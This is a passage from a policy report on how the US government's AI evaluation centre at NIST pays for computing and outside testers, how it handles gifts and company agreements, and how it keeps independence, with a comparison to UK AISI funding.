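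NIST dismissed about 70 people in early March, far fewer than the reports had suggested. A federal judge then ordered several departments, including Commerce, to reinstate their probationary staff. An appeals court lifted the order in April, and Commerce began dismissing people again.

Selecting probationary staff was as damaging as the number selected. An office that has just recruited scarce specialists has a high share of probationary staff, so it is likely to lose the people it worked hardest to get. Someone who gave up a company job and sold shares to join the government would have lost a great deal by being on the list.

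A government-wide hiring freeze also ran from January to October 2025, covering most of fiscal 2025, and may explain some of NIST's unfilled AI positions that year. The staffing figures cannot show how many positions at the centre were vacant, because NIST estimates its positions statistically from how staff divide their time between programmes. This method may be why the AI, quantum and biotechnology programmes all appeared equally well staffed.

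NIST has since devoted a larger share of its workforce to AI. Its research account fell from 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026, while its AI programme gained 12.

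## How do purchasing rules affect the buying of computing power and outside testing?

The US centre has to buy computing time for its testers. The cost depends mainly on how long a model can work on each test and how many attempts it gets.

### What a test run costs

Companies charge for closed models by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. In a hacking test, an AI agent types a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. At each step the model rereads the whole record of its work, so it reads far more text than it writes.

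If each step adds k tokens to the record, n steps use about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, 50 steps use 2.6 million tokens and 100 steps use 10.1 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens, until the software starts replacing older parts of the record with a summary. In the benchmark *Proof of Time* (2026), raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally.

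Developers give a large discount on "cached" text, which the model has already processed. According to *TraceBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens, of which 95% are cached, 4% are new input and 1% are output, would cost about $49, or $263 without the discount. The same number of tokens would cost about $4 with MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model.

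With a limit of 50 million tokens, a model's attempt at one of UK AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The full set has 71 tasks, and AISI gives each model five attempts at each task. At $10 an attempt, that comes to $3,550 per model.

Other tests cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, costs several hundred dollars. PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild existing software from scratch. A single attempt at one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by the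 research group Epoch AI. For its regular ranking, Epoch AI gives models three attempts at each of 30 tasks and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt.

Repeating tests multiplies all these costs. The Hugging Face article describes a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000 with one run each. Eight runs each would cost about $320,000. Some testers save money by running everything once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well models operate a computer, did this, following the practice of an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars per model.

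Testers need to rent or buy chips to run open-weight models. The Hugging Face article assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, four servers with eight chips each would cost $57,600 for 30 days, whether or not the testers kept them busy.

### What a higher token limit finds

Spending more on each attempt can raise a model's score, but the gain varies by test. In a UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, and on HealthBench, a medical test, far more tokens made almost no difference.

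Hacking is one of the tasks where more tokens help. In UK AISI's earlier study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models, limited to 2.5 million tokens, can complete with 80% reliability hacking tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, that rises to roughly 14 hours. A tester with too small a budget could mistake an unfinished attempt for a lack of ability.

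The US centre has used lower limits in at least some of its work. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published under its former name, CAISI, the centre said its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because token budgets differ. *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), from the technology site Doolpa, gives the limits as 500,000 "weighted" tokens for that benchmark and 1 million for two others, including one on hacking. Weighted counts may give cached text less weight, so the gap from 50 million may be smaller than it looks. The centre may also have chosen low limits to compare models on equal terms, and its report does not attribute them to a lack of money.

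An Epoch AI researcher estimated in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. That would be a large share of the centre's $10 million, but the centre could afford it.

Testers also need time with a model and enough access to it, which money alone cannot buy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators said developers sometimes gave them days to study a model before release, rather than the weeks they used to get. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. An office that waits until the model arrives to buy computing time is unlikely to finish testing before release.

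### A $1 million purchase, step by step

Suppose the centre wants $1 million of computing power for the coming year, about a tenth of its budget. It plans to rent chips to run open-weight models and pay for access to several closed ones.

The testers first write down what they need and estimate the price. They should describe the chips by performance, because naming one brand excludes its competitors. A budget officer confirms the money is available, and the department's chief information officer or a delegate approves the technology. The request then goes to NIST's Office of Acquisition and Agreements Management, where a contracting officer handles it. Only a contracting officer can sign for the government, so a chief scientist who clicks "accept" on a cloud company's order form does not create a valid contract.

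The contracting officer next looks for an existing contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, has already agreed terms with thousands of sellers, including resellers of the large cloud services. Since the 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules, agencies have had to turn first to preferred government-wide contracts (National Law Review, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2025). For an order of this size, NIST would normally invite enough sellers to expect at least three quotes.

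If no existing contract fits, NIST can run its own competition. It can also buy from a single supplier if it explains in writing why no other will do. That would be difficult to justify for ordinary chips, which several cloud providers rent out. It is easier to justify for a closed model that only one company makes, though several cloud providers may resell access to it. A contracting officer at a civilian agency can approve a single-supplier purchase only up to $900,000, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. For a $1 million purchase, NIST would need a more senior official's approval, and it may not split the order to avoid this.

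The cloud service must also pass a security review. The government's shared approval programme, FedRAMP, lets one agency reuse another's review, although NIST still has to accept the remaining risk for its own system. The biggest clouds already have approval. Smaller companies that specialise in renting AI chips may be cheaper but lack approval, which has often taken a year or more to get. FedRAMP started a faster, more automated route in 2025. A new AI service can lack approval even when the cloud it runs on has it, which matters to an office whose job is to test new services.

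After the award, a losing bidder can protest to GAO. If it files in time, usually within ten days, the agency has to stop work on the contract unless a senior official finds an urgent reason to continue. GAO has up to 100 days to decide. In fiscal 2024 it upheld 16% of the protests it decided on the merits, but about half of all protesters got some relief, mostly because agencies took corrective action before GAO ruled. Protests are rare compared with the number of federal contracts. NIST can also nearly rule out a protest by placing an order below $10 million through a government-wide contract other than GSA's main one, because bidders generally cannot protest such orders at civilian agencies.

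The choice of route makes an enormous difference to the timetable. The ranges below are rough planning figures for this example, in weeks.

| Step | Order from an approved cloud on an existing contract | New competition won by an unapproved cloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statement of need and internal approvals | 2–4 | 4–8 |
| Market research | 1–2 | 4–8 |
| Quotes or bids, evaluation and award | 4–8 | 12–26 |
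| Security approval | 2–4 | 26–52 |
| Protest | 0 | 14 |
| **Total if each step waits for the last** | **9–18** | **60–108** |

Official figures can make purchasing look much faster than this because they often leave out the early steps. A 2024 GAO report put the Defense Department's median time from asking for bids to awarding a contract or order at about a month for those above $250,000. That figure excludes the time staff spent writing the requirement and finding the money.

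### What the rewritten rules changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. OMB (2026) argues that the government should judge purchasing more by how fast it delivers than by how well people handle paperwork.

During 2025, agencies adopted most of the new FAR text as temporary exceptions to the old rules. The government began proposing the formal rules in June 2026 and had proposed eight of 12 sets by late September, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. It aimed to finish by the end of 2026. A company may therefore hold contracts under the old rules, the temporary text and eventually the final version, as Wiley points out in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

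Several changes should help with ordinary computing purchases. The 2025 text brought together the simpler procedures for buying commercial goods and services up to $7.5 million, and it gave contracting officers more freedom to decide how to compare offers and whether to accept late ones (Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*). An inflation adjustment has since raised the limit to $9 million, so a $1 million computing order falls well within it.

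The proposed rules would do less for NIST than for some other testers. Contracting officers at the Defense Department could approve single-supplier purchases up to $10 million, in line with a recent defence law, while the limit for those at NIST would stay at $900,000. The NSA, which is part of that department, could therefore buy $5 million of access to one company's model with approval from a lower-level official than NIST would need for a $1 million purchase. This is another practical reason why testing might move towards the security agencies, regardless of where officials think it belongs.

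The rewrite cannot remove requirements set by statute, which include competition, the right to protest, the ban on overspending and much of the cloud security system. Contracting officers who are used to the old procedures may also keep following them, since nobody is penalized for collecting more quotes than necessary.

### Paying by use without overspending

A private customer can give a cloud company a card number and find out the cost at the end of the month. But if a federal office promises to pay for whatever it uses, it may commit more than its appropriation, which the Antideficiency Act forbids.

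The usual solution is a spending ceiling. NIST could agree to pay listed prices for actual use up to $1 million and tell the supplier that no spending beyond that is authorized. The supplier can shut off service at the limit, and NIST's own software should block new attempts well before then. A hard stop can waste money. If NIST reaches the limit on day 18 of a 19-day attempt, it has paid for nearly all the tokens and has no result.

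NIST can also commit the money in stages, adding $250,000 each quarter to an order with a $1 million ceiling. That leaves less money tied up if testing is slow. If NIST instead commits the full $1 million at the start and uses only $700,000, it can cancel the unused $300,000 and spend it on something else, because its money does not expire. An agency whose money expires after one year may learn that it has money left over too late to reuse it.

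Prepaid credits avoid a surprise bill, but federal law generally forbids paying for a service before receiving it. An exception for commercial purchases allows an advance of up to 15% of the price. Some sellers package a fixed quantity of use as a product, which looks more like buying a software licence. Whether that counts as delivery depends on the contract, and an office that bought too many credits could lose any that expired unused.

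Standard online terms can also cause trouble because many require the customer to cover the company's legal losses without limit, which a federal office cannot promise to do. Lawyers can usually solve this with a standard government clause that cancels such promises, but someone has to make sure the clause is in the agreement.

### When a model needs three times the tokens

Suppose the $1 million order starts in October. The centre plans ten large tests at $80,000 each and keeps $200,000 in reserve. By the end of March, it has tested five models and spent $400,000.

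In April, a developer releases a model that keeps making progress for three times as long, so a full test costs $240,000. The reserve can cover one such test, because four more ordinary tests would bring the year's total to $960,000. But if the next four models are like it, the five tests will cost $1.2 million, and the order has only $600,000 left for them.

| What the centre could do | Cost of the remaining tests | Result |
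|---|---:|---|
| Test two models in full | $480,000 | Three models get no test |
| Test all five with half the tokens they need | $600,000 | Every score may be too low |
| Raise the ceiling by $600,000 | $1,200,000 | All five get a full test, if the money arrives in time |

Halving the tokens may lower scores less than expected. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 percentage points per doubling. With 25 million tokens, the model would score about 25%. For a broad comparison, five slightly low scores are probably more useful than two accurate ones. However, the additional failures are likely to be on the longest and hardest tasks, which may be the ones that worry a security official most.

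NIST can raise the ceiling quickly if the terms it wrote for the original competition in October included an option for another $1 million at set prices. The contracting officer could then use the option within days of the money becoming available. Without an option, a 60% increase may go beyond what the sellers competed for, in which case NIST would have to hold a new competition or justify staying with the same supplier. A $600,000 increase is small enough for the contracting officer to approve the justification.

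A good contract would solve the purchasing problem in this example, but the centre would still have to find the $600,000. It could take the money from elsewhere in its own budget without exceeding the $10 million ceiling, but it might have to give up a biology study. Money from the rest of NIST would be subject to the limits on moving funds between programmes.

### Buying outside testers

Expert testing is harder to specify than computing power, which is a standard product with a public price. NIST plans to buy more of this testing, and its 2027 budget request would raise spending on research contracts across its AI, quantum and biotechnology programmes to about $18.1 million, from $12.6 million in fiscal 2025.

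When NIST knows exactly what it wants, such as 200 attempts to break a model's safeguards, it can ask for bids and compare them. When it wants new ideas about how to test for biological risk, it can publish a broad agency announcement, which describes a research problem and invites different proposals. Experts judge each proposal on its merits. This suits evaluation research well, but reading proposals takes time, and the people best able to judge them may be the centre's own testers.

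Some of the best outside testers also work for the companies whose models they would examine. Federal rules require contracting officers to look for such conflicts of interest and avoid or reduce them. NIST could bar contractors from testing their own clients' models, but the field has few specialists, so this may leave nobody to do the testing.

Other purchases are poorly suited to public competition. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten flaws could cost as much as the whole computing order in the earlier example. NIST could hardly advertise for this information, which would lose its value if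 the details became public during a bid protest. NIST might do better to ask an intelligence agency for help.

### Faster ways to buy

Federal agencies have several ways around a full competition, but they do not all have the same ones.

| Method | Can NIST use it for AI testing? | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase card, up to $15,000 | Yes | A few runs on a public model | No splitting of larger needs |
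| Existing government-wide contract | Yes | Cloud time, chips and software | Limited to listed sellers |
| Time on a public supercomputer | Yes, if the owner agrees | Open-weight models | Waiting lists and incompatible software |
| Prize contest | Yes | New test methods | No guarantee of a useful entry |
| Other transaction | Probably not under its general powers | Prototypes from companies new to government | Needs permission in a statute |

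The purchase card's $15,000 limit would cover running UK AISI's full set of hacking tasks on four models, at UK AISI's average cost. A card holder does not need competing quotes for such a purchase, though the security rules and the ban on open-ended promises still apply. If the centre knows that it will test a model every month, it has to treat those tests as a single need and buy them together. For purchases above the card limit and up to $350,000, the centre can use simple procedures even when the product is not commercial.

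Public supercomputers have thousands of chips, and NIST can buy time on them from another agency. However, a closed model can run on them only if its developer agrees to install it there. Researchers also often apply for time months ahead, which is fine for studying test methods but not for evaluating a model that arrives at short notice.

A 2010 law lets any federal agency offer prizes, and NIST has used them for communications technology. A contest could bring in clever ways to detect cheating in AI tests from people who would never bid on a government contract, but it would be a poor way to obtain a test by a fixed date.

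An "other transaction" is an agreement for research or a prototype that is exempt from most purchasing rules. The Defense Department used one in June 2025 for its agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million. The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department similar power for its semiconductor programme, but that power does not clearly extend to AI evaluation. Congress could extend it with a one-sentence amendment. This would help only a little with buying computing power, since NIST can already order from the large cloud providers through existing contracts. It would help more with hiring a small testing company that has never dealt with federal accounting rules.

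Research agreements also fall outside purchasing law, but agencies cannot use them to pay the partner. Accepting free access or computing credits from a company being tested creates other problems.

### Do better rules or better buyers matter more?

To test whether strict purchasing rules save money, economists have compared contracts just above and just below the values at which the rules tighten. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) studied US federal contracts near the limit for simplified purchasing, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in October 2010. Contracts bunched just below the limit, a sign that officials were shaping purchases to avoid the extra work. Contracts under the stricter rules had more delays and cost overruns. Carril estimated that the rules prevented some waste, but that for contracts of this size, complying with them cost more than they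 saved. The estimated best limit was well above the existing one, though abolishing the rules could have been very costly.

The government has since moved the limit in that direction, to $350,000. Carril's evidence comes from contracts much smaller than $1 million, so it is not enough to decide which rules should apply to the centre's main computing order.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) gives stronger evidence that freedom can help. It describes an experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in which randomly chosen officers from a group of 600 purchasing officers got more independence from the auditors who approved their spending. They paid 9% less for everyday goods of the same quality, and the savings were larger where the auditors had been slow. Everyday goods are much easier to compare than AI tests, but the result suggests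 that an extra approval can cost money even when nobody is corrupt.

The skill of the purchasing office also matters. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues, 2020) combined US contract records with staff surveys about how capable and cooperative each office was. Because better offices might also get easier contracts, the study used employee deaths, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. If every office had matched NASA, which was among the best, the contracts studied would have had 4.8 million fewer days of delay and $6.7 billion less in cost overruns.

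These studies do not directly compare the effects of purchasing rules and buyers' skill, which probably depend on each other. Given more freedom, a buyer who understands token prices can write a contract with an option for extra computing power in a busy spring, while one who doesn't may sign whatever the cloud company's salesperson proposes. The centre might well benefit more from one experienced contracting officer who works with the testers all year than from a new legal power. This would also be cheaper than most reforms and would not require an act of Congress.

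### What competition protects

Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2022), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied US defence purchases around $25,000, the value above which agencies had to advertise. Advertising attracted more bidders and lowered prices, but it also led to more delays and overruns, mainly for complex purchases, where the cheapest bidder may not do the job well. This evidence suggests that NIST should make suppliers of rented chips compete hard on price, and give more weight to experience when it hires biological testers.

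Giving officials more freedom to choose suppliers also makes favouritism easier. When the Czech Republic let officials choose which companies to invite for contracts below certain values, they set the values of many contracts just under the limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the chance that a company with anonymous owners won. The United States has stronger controls on corruption, but its officials face the same temptation to favour friends when awarding quick contracts.

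An AI evaluator has another reason to keep clear purchasing records. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing power and develop frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon also hold large investments in other AI companies. If the centre bought $1 million of computing from Google without competition and then published a bad result for one of Google's rivals, the rival would ask how Google got the contract. The centre would have a good answer if its file contained three quotes and a clear reason for the choice.

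## May an evaluator accept free access, computing credits or staff from the companies it tests?

A company could offer the US centre free access, computing power or staff, sparing it the trouble of buying them. A small office would find that hard to turn down. In the earlier example, a full test of a long-running model cost $240,000, so ten would use $2.4 million, almost a quarter of the centre's budget. If the developers waived their charges, the centre could spend that money on a biology study instead. The centre can also get access to an unreleased model only from the company that owns it, so it would need that company's goodwill even if it had plenty of money.

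### Why an agency cannot just say yes

An agency may not add to its appropriation from outside sources, which GAO calls "augmentation", unless a statute allows it. Congress limits what agencies do partly by limiting their money, and an agency that could add company money to its budget could run a larger programme than Congress had approved. No single law expressly forbids augmentation. GAO derives the ban from the rule that an agency may spend an appropriation only for its intended purpose, the duty to pay incoming money into the Treasury, and a criminal law against outside pay for officials' government work.

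The duty to pay money into the Treasury dates from 1849. If OpenAI sent NIST a cheque for $1 million and no exception applied, NIST would have to deposit the whole sum in the Treasury, and only a new appropriation could release it. An official who kept the money for the agency could lose their job. NIST's no-year account would not help, because it removes the time limit on spending an appropriation but does not increase the amount.

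An agency also needs a specific statute before it can accept free goods or services, as Armstrong explained on GAO's behalf in *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002). For labour, the Antideficiency Act separately bans "voluntary services" (*31 USC 1342*). The ban has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, but not for regular work that could safely wait.

The ban on voluntary services exists to stop volunteers from later billing the government. GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) found that the Treasury broke the law when it used four unpaid workers in 2010 and 2011, three of whom wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had orally waived any claim to pay, but GAO ruled that it needed written waivers before the work began. With such a waiver, an agency can generally accept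 unpaid help, unless a statute fixes the pay for the job.

An agency can also sign a no-cost contract if the supplier benefits in another way. GAO let the housing department accept free payroll-tracking software from a company that would gain exposure to more than 6,000 users, according to Inside Government Contracts' *No Cost Contract Award Is No Problem According to GAO* (2015). In an earlier case, a company planned conferences for free and made its money from exhibitors and attendees, as Government Executive's *GAO validates use of no-cost contract* (2007) reported.

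A 1991 decision in GAO's treatise comes closer to AI testing. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated freight rates, wanted to let carriers install computers at its headquarters so that people could read their electronically filed rates. GAO allowed this but advised the commission to make sure its staff did not use the computers for their own word processing, because that would have augmented its budget by saving it money on ordinary office equipment.

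### The exceptions open to NIST

The Commerce Department has had its own gift law since 1964. Under the U.S. Code's *Acceptance of gifts and bequests for purposes of the Department*, the Secretary of Commerce can accept money and other property to support the department's work. Gifts of money go into a separate Treasury fund, which the Secretary can spend without a new appropriation. The department must follow the donor's terms as nearly as possible.

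A gift might even let the centre spend more than its $10 million ceiling. GAO decided in 1945 that an agency with the power to accept gifts could spend them beyond a "not to exceed" limit on the same activity, and it still considers the principle valid. The centre's "up to" limit works in much the same way. The appropriations committees might resent a company paying for an expansion they were still debating, though. GAO warned in 1980 that gift funds weaken congressional oversight because they bypass the appropriation process.

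Research agreements are the broader exception. Under the statute that governs them, the laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, and the company can contribute all of these plus money. The laboratory may "accept, retain, and use" what it receives, so it does not have to pass the money to the Treasury. It can use the money to hire people for the project without counting them against the agency's staffing limits, but it cannot pay the company.

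The contributions must support specified research that fits the laboratory's mission, so a company could not use such an agreement to cover the centre's general running costs. The agency must also review its conflict-of-interest standards before it uses this power.

Under the arrangement, the laboratory may not disclose the company's trade secrets or confidential business information. It can also withhold results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company produced them.

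### The centre's agreements with AI companies

In August 2024 the centre made its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties intend to work together. MeriTalk reported that the memoranda gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The centre also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

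By May 2026 the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

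A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST's announcement does not give the legal form of the three new agreements. The form matters because a memorandum cannot by itself give an agency the power to accept free help. NIST has that power by statute if the new documents are research agreements. If they are only memoranda, it needs another authority, such as the gift law or GAO's decisions on contracts with a price of zero.

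*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding. If that is still true, either side can leave without breaking a contract. NIST's 2026 announcement mentions no notice period for leaving and no right for the centre to publish its findings.

Some of the results have reached the public through the companies. In 2025, CAISI, as the centre was then called, said OpenAI and Anthropic had published blog posts about security improvements they made after its tests with UK AISI. It is encouraging that the tests led to repairs, but a company writing about its own product can choose which flaws to describe and will naturally prefer the ones it has fixed.

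### Free use of an unreleased model

The easiest case to defend is one in which a developer lets the centre use an unreleased model for a month at no charge. The model is the thing under test, much as the carriers' computers in the 1991 case displayed the carriers' own rates. The developer also gets an expert report on its product before launch, so the arrangement resembles a contract with a price of zero. A research agreement, with the company contributing the model and the centre contributing its testers, would make the arrangement even easier to defend.

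The gift law fits free model access less well, because GAO defines a gift as a transfer of ownership with nothing given in return. The company keeps the model and receives a report in return for access.

The centre would have to limit its free use of the model to the test. If staff also used the model to write budget papers or to build tests for a competitor's model, the company would be paying for the centre's ordinary work. Opening a separate account for each test and closing it when the test ends would prevent most of this.

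### A $2 million gift of computing credits

Suppose a cloud company that also develops frontier models offers the centre $2 million of credits to spend on any computing it likes. The credits would increase the centre's resources by a fifth, and they look much more like money than access to one model does. In 1948, GAO decided that credits the government received for surplus electricity should be treated as cash. Those credits were payment for a sale, so the decision is only a rough guide, but NIST could not safely assume that computing credits are exempt from the rules on money.

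The Secretary of Commerce could probably accept computing credits under the gift law. That law covers property and does not mention services, so the department's lawyers would have to decide whether a right to future computing time counts as property. NIST could also accept the credits under a research agreement, but only for the project the agreement described.

Accepting the credits might still be unwise. The centre would probably use some of them to test the donor's rivals, and a rival that got a bad result would have even more reason to complain than if the centre had bought the credits without competition. The centre would also get used to a level of testing it could not afford once the credits ran out, which would make it hard to refuse the next offer.

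Credits that could be used only to test the donor's own models would avoid the complaint about rivals, and would be little more than free access.

### An engineer on loan for six months

A company engineer who knows the model could save the testers weeks of confusion, but the law makes borrowing one difficult. If NIST appointed the engineer as a federal employee, the criminal law on outside pay would bar the company from continuing to pay a salary for the government work. The exchange scheme that lets universities and some non-profits lend staff excludes for-profit companies.

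The engineer could instead remain a company employee and help NIST without charge. A written waiver, signed in advance, would keep this from violating the ban on voluntary services. A research agreement is better suited, because the statute governing such agreements expressly lets a laboratory accept staff from its partner.

GAO cautions that even with a waiver, agencies must avoid conflicts of interest and leave inherently governmental work to federal employees. An engineer lent by a company could reasonably set up the model, explain its controls and find out why a test had crashed, but a federal employee should choose the tests, judge the results and sign the report. The engineer should not see another company's unreleased model, even if the centre is short of staff.

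Those limits make the loan worth less than it first appears. NIST budgets $203,000 a year for pay and benefits per new post, so six months of work is worth about $100,000. The centre could get much of the benefit from a company engineer who answered questions by phone.

### Testing a company that the government will not buy from

A related problem arose in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose but Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase the products out (Breaking Defense, 2026).

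The formal Pentagon orders were narrower than the President's instruction. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. An appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority described the risk as the integration of Claude into the department's information systems "by the Department or its contractors" (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, although a federal judge in California had found a parallel action against Anthropic illegal (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

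Testing continued. In April, *US agencies quietly test Anthropic's new model despite Trump ban* (Kumar, 2026) relayed a report that agencies were trying out the new model. That account is second-hand. Better evidence came in May, when the spokesperson told Axios that the centre's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing". In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still listed Anthropic as a partner for testing before release.

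The ban on using Anthropic's products did not end the centre's work with the company. The reason has to be inferred. The Pentagon's orders apply to the Pentagon and its contractors, not to the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. The President's instruction covered Commerce too, but officials may have decided that examining a product is different from using it. That would be sensible, because a government that distrusts a model has more reason to test it. The centre tests Chinese models for much the same reason.

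The position of the NSA, as part of the Defense Department, is less clear. If it ran Claude on an isolated machine for the classified testing, its lawyers might argue either that the model was never integrated into the department's systems or that the test machine is one of those systems. The NSA could avoid the problem by letting the centre run the test or by seeking an exception.

A ban on buying from a company would also make free access more important. An agency allowed to test the company's model but not to pay for it could run the test only if the company waived the charge. The company would then have more control over testing when its relations with the government were at their worst.

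### Can a tester depend on the companies and stay independent?

An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to keep the companies happy. A developer that disliked a report could offer its next model late, allow less time for testing or leave the safeguards on. The testers would know this when they wrote the report, even if the developer made no threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added to the pressure by making the centre the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, so its staff are also supposed to maintain good relations with the companies whose models they judge.

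There is no public evidence that a company has made the centre soften a finding. The clearest interference so far was the government's own pause on public reports, and that secrecy makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

The government also has some power over the companies. The Commerce Department runs export controls, for example. In June 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company told Axios that it had to cut off all customers to comply. A developer might well hesitate before refusing to cooperate with an office in the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a friendly tester to a regulator.

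If the centre paid for access, it would no longer owe the company a favour, but the company could still refuse to sell it an unreleased model. Car safety tests are easier to keep independent because the government can buy an ordinary car from a dealer. Once a model is released, the centre can similarly test the public product through an ordinary paid account, which would also show whether the company had changed the model since the earlier test.

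A right to publish would help more. The centre's agreements could give a company 30 days to point out trade secrets or dangerous details, with no veto over the rest. A company could still withdraw after a bad report, but it would have agreed in advance that bad reports were possible, so withdrawing would look like retaliation. This right would protect the centre only from companies, so it is of little use while the White House keeps the findings private.

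If the law required companies to give evaluators access, they could not threaten to withdraw it. The EU AI Office can require access, but the United States would need an act of Congress to do so. The June order is voluntary and deliberately avoids a licensing system. Even under a legal duty, companies might provide only a bare connection to the model. Testers also need engineers to answer questions promptly and tell them about features they did not know to ask about, and such help is hard to compel.

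An evaluator with several sources of access depends less on any one company. The centre now has agreements with five developers, and it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. But access to other models doesn't substitute for access to one that its developer withholds.

Outside auditors could give the public a second opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor that the company chooses and pays has even more reason to please it than the centre does. Still, two testers paid by different sources are better than one, provided both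 have access to the same model and at least one can publish its findings.

The centre could also publish a simple record for every major release, showing whether the developer offered access, how many days the testers had and whether the safeguards were off. The record would not reveal how to misuse a model. It would show Congress which companies were cooperating, and a developer that cut the testers' time after a critical report would have to explain why.

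## How did Britain and the European Union build their evaluators under their own rules?

UK AISI does much the same work as the US centre, but it has several times the money and more than 100 technical staff. It is also part of an ordinary government department, funded by annual votes in Parliament and staffed by civil servants. Some of Britain's budget and pay rules are looser than America's but others are stricter, although they should be looser if such rules are the main obstacle for public evaluators. The EU AI Office has a legal power over AI companies that the other two lack.

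### The money behind UK AISI

In April 2023 the British government announced an AI taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into AISI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The government also promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

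The £100 million is hard to trace into later budgets. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent, lists no research spending for the institute in 2024–25. In its February memorandum to Parliament, DSIT (2026) explained that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", although it had opened about 17 months earlier. The most likely explanation is that AISI first got its own budget line that year.

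DSIT originally planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26, the yearly figure on the institute's website, and raised this to £69 million during the year. For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) planned £60 million, a 13% cut from £69 million, and its published research plans keep the budget at £60 million a year until 2029–30.

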